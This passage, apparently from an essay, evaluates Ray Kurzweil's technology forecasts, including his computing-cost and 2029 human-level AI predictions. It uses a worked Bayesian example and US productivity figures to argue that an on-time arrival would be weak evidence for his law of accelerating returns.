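| 105 claims for 2019 | 24% true, 67% false |
| $1,000 buys about 10¹⁶ operations a second in 2023 | About 100 times too high |
| Human-level AI by 2029 | Pending |
| People merge with AI by 2045 | Pending |

For specific claims about the distant future, 42 per cent is respectable. Many of the claims that were false in 2012, when the volunteers checked the first set, had come true by 2020. Kurzweil was often right about the direction of technology but too optimistic about its speed. This record supports his reputation as an observer of technology, but not his law of accelerating returns, which is a claim about speed.

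The computing forecast has the same problem. Kurzweil expected $1,000 to buy 10²⁶ operations a second by the mid-2040s. To reach that by 2045 from the actual level in 2023, computing per dollar would have to grow about 3.5-fold every year. *Letters from Prometheus* calls 10¹⁵ or 10¹⁶ much more likely, but that forecast is also bold, because it implies growth of only 11 to 23 per cent a year.

Kurzweil's prediction of human-level AI by 2029 has held up better. In AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5*, a writer who spent graduate school thinking Kurzweil was an idiot admits that this view is now hard to defend, but still bets against human-level AI by 2029. The business professor Ethan Mollick, cited by Mowshowitz, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" a general intelligence, or a "jagged" one, meaning brilliant at some things and poor at others. Kurzweil sets a higher standard, requiring a machine to match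 people in every intellectual field.

Sarosiek (2025) argues in *Ray Kurzweil's manifesto of technological utopia* that Kurzweil's 2029 and 2045 dates reflect "metaphysical conviction" more than evidence. That may describe Kurzweil's attitude toward the dates, but it is an unfair description of the 2029 prediction itself, which has a date and a result that people could recognize. The criticism fits his law of cosmic acceleration much better.

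If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, that would be weak evidence for his law of accelerating returns. He estimated that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ operations a second and expected $1,000 to buy that much computing in 2023. It bought about a hundredth of that. If human-level AI still arrives on time, part of the reason will be that companies spent billions on computing and training methods improved. People who reject his law could have predicted the same result from recent test scores.

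Suppose a reader gives the law a 10 per cent chance of being true. She thinks human-level AI by 2029 is 90 per cent likely if the law is true and 60 per cent likely if it is false. After a success, she should raise her confidence in the law to

(0.1 × 0.9) / (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.6) ≈ 14 per cent

After a failure, the same calculation lowers it to under 3 per cent. The numbers are only an illustration, but a success that both sides expected is always weak evidence.

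The law is supposed to cover technology as a whole, so better evidence about it would come from outside computing. One broad measure is productivity. Letters from Prometheus reports that productivity in the United States grew by 112 per cent between 1950 and 1984, but by only 73 per cent between 1985 and 2019. These figures end before the current generation of AI, so they are weak evidence about the 2030s, but they cover 70 years in which, by Kurzweil's account, progress should have been speeding up.
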